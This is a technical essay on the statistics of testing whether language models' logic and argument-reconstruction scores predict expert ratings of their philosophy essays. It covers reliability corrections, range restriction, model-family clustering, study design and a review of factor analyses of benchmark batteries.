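The correction can mislead if the reliabilities are wrong. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes a dispute over research that assumed a reliability of 0.60 for measures of job performance, based on the few studies that reported one. Assuming a lower reliability makes the correction larger. If the essay ratings in the example had a reliability of 0.80 rather than 0.60, the corrected correlation would be about 0.63 instead of 0.72. Moss (2026) warns in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* that coefficient alpha, the most common estimate of reliability, can be too low when some items measure the ability better than others.

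When the ratings are averages over several raters, the correction should use the reliability of the average, but it is easy to use that of a single rater by mistake. In the earlier example, a single marker had a reliability of 0.47 and the average of three had 0.73. Correcting a correlation of 0.50 with the reliability of the average gives 0.59, but using the single marker's reliability would give 0.73.

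When reliability is low, the corrected correlation is also unstable. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated pairs of psychological tasks with a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic noise. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. They point out that testing more people reduces only the random error in a correlation, and that reducing the downward bias requires more trials per person. In an essay study, adding models would therefore reduce the random error, but reducing the bias would require more questions and raters per model.

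Spearman's formula also assumes that errors in the tests are unrelated to errors in the ratings. This fails if the same irrelevant quality, such as polished prose, raises both test scores and ratings. Suppose reconstruction skill and essay quality are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The AI judge that scores the test and the philosophers who rate the essays both give higher marks for polish, which adds the same component, with a variance of 0.5, to both measures. Random noise adds a further 0.5 to each. The observed correlation is then 0.5/2 = 0.25. Repeating the measurements would give a reliability of 1.5/2 = 0.75 for each, because the effect of polish is stable. The formula would therefore raise the correlation to 0.33, further from the true value of zero. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives the general result, in which shared errors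 become part of the covariance between the measures.

Shared scoring methods do seem to affect benchmark results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, predicted that two benchmarks would rank models similarly about twice as strongly as sharing a concept such as reasoning did. An essay study should therefore have programs score the sub-skill tests wherever possible and people rate the essays.

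### The range of models

Range restriction lowers the correlation because, among models with nearly equal logic scores, other things will explain most of the differences between their essays. The usual formula for estimating the correlation over the full range is:

r(full range) = u × r / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

Here r is the correlation in the sample, and u is the standard deviation of test scores over the full range divided by the standard deviation in the sample. If r is 0.30 and u is 2, the estimated correlation over the full range is 0.60 / √1.27 ≈ 0.53. Conversely, a correlation of 0.53 over the full range would fall to 0.30 in a sample with half the spread.

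Researchers who study university admissions know this problem well because they usually see results only for the students who got in. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people it has already selected. Studying only the most capable models risks the same mistake.

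There is some evidence of this at the frontier. In the persuasion study, the average correlation between tests was 0.35 among ten mostly smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, but 0.00 among five frontier models. Some of this drop probably had other causes, since capable models sometimes refused manipulative tasks and five models is a very small sample. When *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared only summarisation systems with similar automatic scores, its best estimate of the correlation between human judgement and ROUGE, a popular formula for scoring summaries, was close to zero.

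Including very weak models causes the opposite problem, an inflated correlation. Mathur and colleagues examined 22 systems for translating English into German, two of which were much worse than the rest. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 with all 22 systems and 0.81 without those two. For another metric, YiSi-2, it fell from 0.92 to −0.01. YiSi-2 scores separated the two worst systems from the rest but were useless for ranking the other 20. Including a few tiny language models in an essay study could make almost any test look predictive, particularly since Kearns found that model size dominates scores across many benchmarks.

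Researchers should choose the range of models according to what they want to know. A developer deciding which of two frontier models to use for philosophy needs a correlation among models of roughly that quality. Someone who wants to know whether logic and essay quality have improved together since 2023 needs a wide range. The formula can't fully replace testing the right models, because it assumes that ratings rise with test scores in a straight line and scatter equally around that line at every score. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* says that corrected values are generally less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail. But if logic matters only up to the point where a model stops contradicting itself, the correlation could be zero among frontier models and positive across the full range. The formula would then give the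 wrong value for the full range, because it leaves a correlation of zero at zero.

Publishing the slope of the best-fitting line and the typical size of its errors would help because, if the assumptions hold, neither depends on the range of test scores.

Mathur and colleagues propose identifying outliers from the human ratings alone. Suppose six models have average ratings of 7.0, 6.8, 6.5, 6.4, 6.1 and 2.0. The median is 6.45, and the median distance from it is 0.35, which they multiply by 1.483 to get 0.52. They flag any model rated more than 2.5 times 0.52, or 1.3 points, from the median, so the model rated 2.0 is an outlier. The rule ignores test scores because a model with a high test score and terrible essays is evidence against the test and should stay in the data. Dropping outliers can still hide a case where the test score is badly wrong, so researchers should report the correlation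 both with and without them.

### How little a few models can show

Even with perfect measurement, a small sample of models may by chance give a misleading correlation. The usual way to calculate the margin of error is to convert r into a quantity called *Fisher's z*:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For roughly bell-shaped data, z is approximately normally distributed with a variance of 1/(N − 3), as *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.50, z is 0.549 and its standard error is 1/√17 ≈ 0.243. The 95% interval for z is 0.549 ± 0.475, which becomes 0.07 to 0.77 after converting back to r. The results for other sample sizes are:

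| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.50 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

With 20 models, the data are compatible with both a nearly useless test and a very good one. Published studies sometimes use far fewer models. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared benchmarks with human evaluations using four models, all versions of Llama 2 Chat. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) correlated its results with outside benchmarks across five models, and sensibly calls the values "descriptive rather than significant".

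Mathur and colleagues show how unstable such correlations can be. For German-to-English translation, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings across the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 across the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. A low correlation among the four best models in an essay study could also be due to chance.

To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% *power*), a study needs about 3 + (2.80/z)² models, where z is the Fisher transform of the true correlation. It needs about 29 models if the true correlation is 0.50 and 85 if it is 0.30. Small studies that find a significant correlation also tend to overestimate it. With 20 models, only a correlation of at least 0.44 is significant at the usual 5% level, so if the true correlation were 0.30, every significant positive result would be too high by at least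 0.14. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* demonstrates this effect by repeatedly drawing small samples from a large dataset with a true correlation of 0.3.

Better measurement can partly make up for a shortage of models. Suppose the corrected correlation of 0.72 from the earlier example is the true one. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, researchers would expect to observe 0.50 and would need 29 models. Raising the reliabilities to 0.95 and 0.81 would raise the expected correlation to 0.63 and reduce the number of models needed to about 17. The test scores are the easiest measurements to improve. Deutsch and colleagues found that researchers get more precise correlations if they score systems automatically on a full test set rather than only on the texts that people have rated. Similarly, models can answer thousands of logic items even if philosophers read only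 six of their essays.

Correcting for noise afterwards doesn't narrow the margin of error. With 24 models and an observed correlation of 0.50, Moss's method gives the corrected value of 0.72 an interval from about 0.25 to 1, assuming the reliabilities are estimated from the same 24 models. Treating the reliabilities as exactly known would raise the lower limit only to 0.28, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of models.

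### Models from the same family

These calculations assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer often share training data, training methods and a writing style. *PhyloLM* (2024) predicted language models' benchmark scores from a measure of how closely the models are related. That measure accounted for about 48% of the variance between models.

Suppose a developer trains its models heavily on logic and also gives them a prose style that philosophers like. If four of its models are in the study, all four will have high test scores and high ratings. These results mostly reflect one developer's choices, so they don't amount to four separate pieces of evidence that skill at logic goes with good philosophy.

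Models from the same family tend to score alike, which reduces the effective sample size. Suppose each family has m models, and two models from the same family correlate at a on the test and at b on the ratings. Then N models give roughly as much information about the correlation as N / [1 + (m − 1)ab] independent ones. With 24 models in eight families of three, and a and b both 0.7, the effective sample size is 24/1.98 ≈ 12. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.50 then widens from [0.12, 0.75] to about [−0.10, 0.83].

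Researchers can estimate the interval by resampling whole families, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*. A computer draws families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many families as the original sample. It includes every model from each family drawn, computes the correlation, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If one family produces most of the correlation, the correlation will drop whenever that family is left out, so the interval will be wide. Resampling individual models would usually keep some of that family's members in the sample, so the interval would not show how much the result depends on that family. Desai and colleagues used the cluster bootstrap on their 53 models, which came from 31 families.

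With only a handful of families, the bootstrap becomes unreliable and often gives intervals that are too narrow. Researchers should therefore also remove each family in turn and report how much the correlation changes. More ambitiously, they could estimate one correlation between families and another within them. Linguists do this because related languages aren't independent either. *Computational Typology* (2025) estimated the correlation between two grammatical features after separating out what languages shared with their families. The estimate was 0.50, but the interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98. With two or three models per family, an essay study would probably give a similarly imprecise estimate of the correlation within families.

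### A complete study

A realistic study could use 24 models, two from each of 12 families. Each model would write one essay on each of six questions, and three philosophers would rate each of the 144 essays. At half an hour per reading, the 432 readings would take 216 hours.

If the same three philosophers did all the reading, each would need 72 hours. It would be better to recruit 18 and assign three to each question, so that each philosopher reads 24 essays in 12 hours. With the variances assumed earlier, this would also raise the reliability of the models' average ratings from 0.81 to 0.85, and the researchers could still measure how much the philosophers agree.

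Before collecting data, the researchers should *preregister* the study by publishing a time-stamped plan. The plan should name the models, define the families and list the rules for excluding data. It should also cover refusals, since a model might refuse to defend a repugnant moral view. In the persuasion study, Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refused and empty attempts as zero. Excluding those attempts raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34, so researchers who chose the rule after seeing both results could pick the one they preferred.

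The plan should also name a single main correlation. Three sub-skills and six rubric dimensions produce 18 possible correlations. If none of the relations were real and the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried 18 ways of grouping their persuasion tests. One grouping looked significant, with a 2.1% probability of so strong a result by chance, but this rose to 23% when they corrected for the number of groupings. A sensible main correlation would be between the models' average essay ratings and the average of their three sub-skill scores. The researchers should first divide each sub-skill score by its standard deviation, so that the test with the widest spread doesn't dominate the average.

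A pilot can determine how long the tests should be. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran each of their tests on five models and estimated the variance between models (s_b²) and the variance between a single model's results on different items (s_w²). They then chose the number of items n that would make the reliability, s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²/n), equal to 0.90, which gives n = 9 s_w²/s_b². For a logic test on which models typically get 60% right, s_w² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, s_b² is 0.0064 and the test needs about 340 items. If the standard deviation is 4 points, it needs 1,350. Because five models give a poor estimate of s_b², Dementaviciute and colleagues used 1.5 times as many items as the formula required where they could.

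The researchers should run the sub-skill tests and post the scores publicly before any model writes an essay. Otherwise they might drop a test item as "unfair" or change how an AI judge marks counterexamples after noticing which models write well. The models then write the essays, and the philosophers rate them blind. The researchers should report the uncorrected correlation as the main result, with its interval from resampling families, and include the corrected values and the results without outliers beside it as secondary analyses.

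If models within a family correlate at 0.7 on both measures, the 24 models provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then have an interval from about 0.01 to 0.80, and one of 0.70 an interval from about 0.31 to 0.89. The study could therefore detect a strong relation, but failing to find one wouldn't show that the tests are useless.

The same 216 hours might be better spent on more models. Using 36 models and two raters per essay would still require 432 readings, and assigning different raters to each question would give a reliability of about 0.82, only slightly lower than 0.85. Adding models is worthwhile only if they come from new families, which may be hard to find, since Dementaviciute and colleagues' 15 models already came from nine developers.

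### Forecasting the ratings of later models

To test prediction as well, the researchers should publish the fitted line and wait for new models. They should test each new model on fresh items and record a forecast of its essay ratings before it writes any essays. Philosophers should then rate its essays alongside some of the original ones, which serve as anchors.

Each forecast needs a margin of error, which may be disappointingly wide. Suppose the original models' ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. Without a test, the best forecast for a similar new model is the average rating, with a 95% margin of about 2.1 points either way. A test that correlates at 0.50 with the ratings reduces this only to about 1.9 points, because the typical error is proportional to √(1 − r²), which is still 0.87 when r is 0.50. Halving the margin would require a correlation of about 0.87.

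The old correlation may also fail to hold for new models. Mathur and colleagues cite research showing that BLEU's correlation with human ratings changed every year from 2006 to 2016 for translation between English and German. It was low in most of the early years, possibly because some good systems used hand-written rules and tended to get low BLEU scores. Evidence from current benchmarks is more encouraging. Desai and colleagues analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately, and their main findings held in both groups. But they studied how benchmarks relate to each other, not to essay ratings.

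One successful forecast could be luck, so the researchers should forecast the ratings of several models from different families. They should compare the errors in these forecasts with those of a simple rule that uses no sub-skill tests, such as predicting that each new model will get the same rating as its developer's previous model. If the forecasts aren't more accurate than this rule, the tests will be of little practical use for predicting essay ratings, however high the original correlation was.

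## What factor analysis of benchmark batteries shows

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. A correlation between logic scores and essay ratings could therefore arise because both depend on something that nearly every benchmark measures. *Factor analysis* is the standard method for estimating how many abilities explain scores on a set of tests, or *battery*. Charles Spearman developed it in 1904 to study human intelligence. Researchers have applied it to AI benchmarks since 2023 and have found between one and eight factors.

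### The factor model

In the factor model, each test score is a weighted sum of a few underlying factors, plus error:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's scores, with each test's scores rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the AI models. The much shorter list f contains the model's levels on the factors, which nobody observes directly. The table L contains the *loadings*, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The error e covers random noise and any skill or quirk that affects only one test.

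Suppose that researchers give many AI models three logic tests and three reconstruction tests, and find these (invented) correlations:

| | Validity | Countermodels | Proofs | Choose a premise | Write a premise | State the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Countermodels | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Proofs | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
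| Choose a premise | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Write a premise | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| State the conclusion | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 |

A model with two correlated factors, logic and reconstruction, can explain this table. In the model, each test loads at 0.8 on its own factor and at 0 on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.75. Two logic tests should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a logic test should correlate with a reconstruction test at 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48. The factors account for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in each test, and the other 36% is error.

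A single factor can't explain the correlations in the table. If it could, each correlation would be the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor, so multiplying the validity–countermodels correlation by the correlation between the two premise tests (choose and write) would give the same result as multiplying the validity–choose correlation by the countermodels–write correlation. The actual products are 0.41 and 0.23.

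*Principal component analysis* (PCA) looks similar but has no error term. It combines the tests to capture as much of their total variance as possible, including variance that belongs to just one test. In the example, the first component captures 62% of the total variance. The first factor, before any rotation, accounts for 56%, and the six-point difference is variance that the tests don't share. Kearns points out that anyone who uses PCA to measure abilities implicitly assumes that quirks of wording and answer format don't affect the scores. If an odd answer format lowers some AI models' scores on one benchmark, factor analysis can treat this effect as error, but PCA has to include it in the supposed abilities.

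### How many factors, and which way round

Researchers usually start with *eigenvalues* to choose the number of factors. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for when each test contributes a variance of 1. The six eigenvalues in the example are 3.72, 0.84 and four of 0.36.

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which gives one factor here. Another common rule adds factors until they capture some share of the total variance, and a share of 85% gives four. *Parallel analysis*, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those of random data of the same size. Six unrelated tests would have a second eigenvalue of about 1 or slightly higher. The second eigenvalue here is 0.84, so Horn's original version also gives one factor.

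All three rules indicate one factor for a table that two factors generated. They would be more accurate with more tests or less closely related factors, but the example shows that a one-factor result is weak evidence for a single ability, since several abilities that rise and fall together could produce the same result.

Once the number is fixed, there are still infinitely many sets of loadings that fit equally well. *Rotation* means choosing among them, usually to make the factors easier to interpret. Here are three solutions for the example:

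| Solution | Loadings of the logic tests | Loadings of the reconstruction tests | Correlation between factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrotated | 0.75 and 0.28 | 0.75 and −0.28 | 0 |
| Rotated, uncorrelated factors | 0.73 and 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.73 | 0 |
| Rotated, correlated factors | 0.80 and 0 | 0 and 0.80 | 0.75 |

The unrotated solution has a large general factor, which accounts for about 88% of the variance that the tests share, and a small factor that contrasts logic with reconstruction. The two rotated solutions have a logic factor and a reconstruction factor of equal size. These descriptions fit the data equally well, so a study that reports a dominant general factor and one that reports several separate skills may be describing the same pattern of scores.

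Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fix the rotation of the factors by choosing *anchor* benchmarks, which they assume depend on only one ability. In a philosophy battery, a countermodel test could be the anchor for logic, but the results would then depend on the assumption that building countermodels takes no other ability.

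### The first studies

Kearns summarises the two studies that brought factor analysis to language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and co-authors analysed 29 models on 34 tasks. Using parallel analysis, they found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension was the largest, with 33% of the shared variance. It correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of *parameters*, the adjustable values in a model that are usually counted to measure its size. The factor model fitted badly by social science conventions, as they expected with so small a sample. Because the study had more tasks than language models, it's hard to be very confident that there are exactly three factors.

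Ilić and Gignac (2024) took the 3,862 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran standard tests on openly available models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They first tried to sort the tests into abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a structure with a general factor, on which every test loaded, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Model size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor.

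### Eight factors

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold. The factors with the most tasks were general language understanding and long-document comprehension. Others covered specialised knowledge, graduate-level reasoning and numerical precision.

Maimon and colleagues tested the result by repeating the analysis and measuring how far the factors turned, where 0° means no change. Leaving out a random 30% of the AI models turned them by less than 14°, and leaving out any one task turned them by at most 2.4°, so the eight factors don't depend on a few unusual models or tasks. With six or seven factors instead of eight, the angles rose to between 43° and 60° as distinct skills merged. None of this shows that eight is the true number of skills, and the researchers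 say they aren't claiming it does.

The factors' names call for some caution. Maimon and colleagues had language models propose them after looking at the tasks with the highest loadings. The factor called "Social / Ethical Judgment" has its highest loading, 0.38, on CivilComments, a test of recognising toxic comments. It therefore accounts for only 14% of the variance in that test. Despite its name, the factor gives no reason to expect that models with high scores on it would write better essays on ethics.

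Even the factor closest to logic includes tests of other things. Two tests of whether one text follows from another, QNLI and RTE, load on it at 0.92 and 0.89, but a test of social bias also loads on it at 0.73 and a grammar test at 0.57. MNLI, a third test of whether one text follows from another, loads instead on general language understanding, at 0.82. Tests that look alike can evidently measure different things, so researchers shouldn't assume that three tests belong together just because they are all called tests of "logic".

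Maimon and colleagues also compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between anonymous replies from two models. This is one of the few comparisons between a factor analysis and human judgements of free-form text. For the 13 models in both datasets, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking, compared with only 0.28 when the scores came from PCA, which they count in favour of factor analysis. However, a plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86, and one test of answering questions from several documents reached 0.97. With 13 models, these differences could easily be luck, especially the 0.97, which was the highest of 44 tasks. Still, these results give no sign that factor scores predict human preferences better than a simple average does.

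Maimon and colleagues found that the public's preferences were only weakly related to graduate-level reasoning and precision. They describe the entailment factor as one that voters penalise, perhaps because models that do well on it give cautious or rigid replies. Philosophers would presumably care more than the public about whether a conclusion follows. But if they also preferred fluent, confident essays, a logic score might not predict their ratings.

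### One factor

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found the opposite with newer and harder benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance.

The benchmarks cover a wide range of content. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest loading (0.94), and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had the lowest (0.77). A mathematics contest loaded at 0.87 and a test of following instructions at 0.86. A one-factor model therefore predicts a correlation of about 0.75 (0.87 × 0.86) between those two, although solving equations and following formatting instructions seem to have little in common.

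If a logic test and essay ratings both had loadings like these, they would correlate strongly even if writing philosophy required no logic. A correlation of 0.6 would then be unremarkable, because a coding benchmark might predict the ratings just as well.

The general factor may not extend to every test, though. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average on these correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, in which a model has to complete a pattern of shapes shown as an image, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With only ten models, the margin of error on that figure runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, and the models were generally worse with images than with text, so the result is at most a hint that some tests fall outside the general factor. Since essay writing could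 be another such test, and is rather unlike anything in the battery, the ten benchmarks can't settle whether essay quality belongs to the same factor.

### Kearns's analysis of 4,395 models

Kearns's study is the most useful of these for this question because Kearns includes several logic tasks and tries to separate ability from size. The study uses 4,395 open models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, so the study includes none of the newest models.

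The battery consists of 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark. They include judging whether an argument is valid (*formal fallacies*), ordering objects from a few clues (*logical deduction*) and finding the truth value of a formula (*Boolean expressions*). Others involve counting objects, detecting sarcasm and recommending films. Rank correlations between pairs of subtasks averaged 0.64. The lowest was 0.11, between judging sentences about sport and *web of lies*, a puzzle about who is telling the truth. Parallel analysis suggested five factors.

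Kearns compared four versions of the factor model, which differ in two ways. One is whether the equations include the AI model's size as a cause of its abilities. In the versions that include it, the factor scores depend on w × log(size), where w measures how much each ability grows with size.

The other difference is whether the scores are first transformed to take account of guessing and of the ceiling at 100%. With c for the accuracy of random guessing, the core of the transformation is:

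log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

On a question with two options, c is 0.5. A score of 75% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.39 and 95% becomes 2.20. The step from 90% to 95% counts for more than half as much as the step from 75% to 90%, although it is a third as large in percentage points. This weighting is reasonable because progress typically follows an S-shaped curve, with small models scoring near chance and the best models scoring close together near the top.

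**Fit.** All four versions fitted acceptably by the usual standards. On the transformed scores, adding size made the ordinary measures of fit slightly worse. The root-mean-square error of approximation, for which 0 is best, rose from 0.062 to 0.068. But adding size improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a factor model for making the data probable and penalises it for each extra parameter:

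AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

Lower is better, and the AIC fell from 222,038 to 218,743. So knowing an AI model's size does help to account for its scores.

When the analysis used raw scores and left out model size, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. When it used transformed scores and included model size, no factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first covered simple tasks such as counting objects, the second sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, and the third keeping track of changes over many steps.

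The three logic tasks split across two factors, neither of which is specifically about logic. The Boolean expressions task loads on the first factor, along with counting objects and recommending films. Formal fallacies and logical deduction load moderately on the second, on which tasks like detecting sarcasm load highest. Averaging the three into a "logic score" would therefore mix the two factors.

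The factors may partly reflect difficulty. Kearns reports that the first ability starts to improve in fairly small models, the second in larger ones and the third mostly in the largest. Formal fallacies and sarcasm might therefore share a factor simply because models begin to succeed at both at around the same size. The shared factor doesn't establish that judging arguments and understanding what people mean are one ability, though essay ratings would be easier to predict if they were.

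**Held-out tasks.** Kearns then left out one subtask at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used these to predict scores on the missing one. The prediction was fitted on the lowest-scoring 80% of models and tested on the top 20%, so it had to extend to better models than it had seen. The table shows the mean squared errors on the transformed scale:

| Held-out subtask | Factors with size | PCA | Size alone |
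| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal fallacies | 0.86 | 1.09 | 4.41 |
| Logical deduction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| Boolean expressions | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Average of all 19 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 3.56 |

The factors beat PCA on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that difference comes from a single subtask about timetables, *temporal sequences*. Both methods beat model size alone by a much larger margin. Together, scores on tasks that seem unrelated to logic, such as film recommendation and sarcasm, predict how well a model will do on logic. They might also predict essay ratings, but a study that tested only logic, reconstruction and counterexamples could not show whether they do.

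### Why the studies disagree

The headline figures are less comparable than they look:

| Study | AI models | Factors kept | Share of the largest factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and co-authors | 29 | 3 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 2 | 65.6% of total variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 8 | – |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 1 | 75% of total variance |
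| Kearns, raw scores | 4,395 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| Kearns, transformed scores and size | 4,395 | 5 | 41% of shared variance |

The percentage of the shared variance that a factor explains is always at least as large as the percentage of the total variance it explains. In the six-test example, the unrotated general factor explains 88% of the shared variance and 56% of the total.

The choice of benchmarks limits how many factors a study can find. Ten tests can't determine more than six factors, because there would be too few correlations to estimate all the loadings. Maimon and colleagues used 44 tasks, which allow many more factors, and their battery included groups of similar tests, such as several of reading comprehension. Such a group tends to produce its own factor. A battery with ten logic tests would probably yield a logic factor, whereas a single logic test would contribute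 only to the general factor and the error term.

Scoring methods can also create factors. In Maimon and colleagues' battery, an AI judge, DeepSeek-R1, marked all 19 tasks that required a written answer. Any bias in its marking would make those scores correlate. Desai and colleagues' finding about shared scoring formats makes this a realistic worry.

A wide spread in capability among the AI models also inflates the correlations between tests, which produces a large first factor. It inflates the correlations between tests and ratings too. Ilić and Gignac removed most near-duplicate models, but Kearns kept every model with complete results, including any that were slight variations on others. Kearns's 4,395 models therefore provide far less independent information than 4,395 distinct models would.

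Rotation probably explains much of the difference between finding one factor and finding eight. Maimon and colleagues treat the skills they identify as uncorrelated, so a general ability has to appear as moderate loadings spread over several factors, as in the second solution for the six tests. Their eight factors are compatible with a strong tendency for the same models to do well on everything.

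### Is the general factor an ability or a trace of scale?

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability", by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests. Kearns argues that it is better explained as a stand-in for model size. Parameter count can predict a language model's scores on most tests, so a factor that appears to measure general ability can easily reflect size instead. Factor analyses of people don't have this problem, because people have no parameter count. In Kearns's raw data, the dominant factor was related to size (R² = 0.47). It disappeared when Kearns included size and transformed the scores, and Kearns concludes that it was an illusion.

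This argument has a serious gap, because transforming the scores without including size produced almost the same factors, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of size. Kearns's factors can also correlate with each other, and those correlations may still reflect a general ability.

Other results in the same thesis suggest that most of what makes models good at many tasks at once can't be predicted from their number of parameters. After Kearns removed the part of each subtask's scores that size could predict, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, so the first component went from 62% of the total variance to 49%. Size alone was also a poor predictor of the held-out tasks.

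A defender of Kearns could reply that parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it ignores how much text a model was trained on. Researchers count this text in *tokens* (words or parts of words) and commonly estimate the computation used in training as 6 × parameters × tokens. By this formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Kearns's analysis would treat the second model as nearly nine times larger. A better measure of scale might explain much more of the general factor.

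Cai and colleagues allow for this by giving each model's abilities two sources:

θ = α + βx

Here x contains the model's size and number of training tokens, and β measures how much each ability grows with them. The term α is shared by a model family and represents how efficiently its developer turns those resources into ability, for example through better data. If two families with the same x differ across all benchmarks, the difference comes from α, not scale. Cai and colleagues apply the approach to hundreds of open models on 12 benchmarks and report that patterns that vary by skill and family fit the scores better than one overall trend.

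"Ability" and "trace of scale" may also be compatible explanations. Older children know more words than younger ones, but a vocabulary test still measures vocabulary rather than age. Similarly, training at a larger scale may give a model a real, general ability that improves its scores on everything. In Kearns's equations, size acts through abilities, although Kearns cautions that observational data can't establish causation.

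Benchmark scores may also be correlated because developers train for all the benchmarks they know their customers look at. Newer models would then score higher on all of them without having any single underlying ability. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether the evidence indicates general intelligence or "achievement", meaning roughly what a model has been taught. Correlations between benchmarks can't settle that question.

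Researchers studying essay ratings need to know whether the general factor persists among models of the same scale. If it does, they will have to separate logic from general ability even when they compare only such models. If it doesn't, they could remove much of the problem by choosing models trained with similar resources. This would be hard for the leading commercial models, because developers often don't disclose what resources they used.

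### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou and co-authors published in *Nature* in 2026, infers abilities from the demands of each question rather than from correlations. A language model uses written rubrics to rate those demands from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. An AI model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if it answers 90% of questions correctly at level 2 for logic, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, its logic ability is 3.

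This figure doesn't depend on which other AI models are in the study, and it doesn't require choosing a factor rotation. Logic and sarcasm would also stay distinct even though their scores rise together, because the rubrics define them separately. But the figure depends on the rubrics being right. If a puzzle takes careful reading more than logic and the rater marks it as a logic question, no pattern in the scores will automatically correct the mistake.

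Researchers could rate essay questions in the same way. A question about whether a valid argument can beg the question might demand more logic than one about the value of friendship. If so, logic scores should predict ratings better on the first question. This would be a sharper test than one overall correlation. The method requires each essay to count as a success or a failure, so philosophers would have to set a threshold, such as a rating of 7 or higher, which would discard some of the information in their ratings.

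### Where would essay ratings fit?

None of these batteries includes expert-rated philosophy. Kearns's tasks are all multiple-choice, and an AI judged the written answers in Maimon and colleagues' battery. Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks mostly cover science, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Some batteries include MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions about philosophy, but choosing the correct description of Kant's view is quite different from defending a view of one's own.

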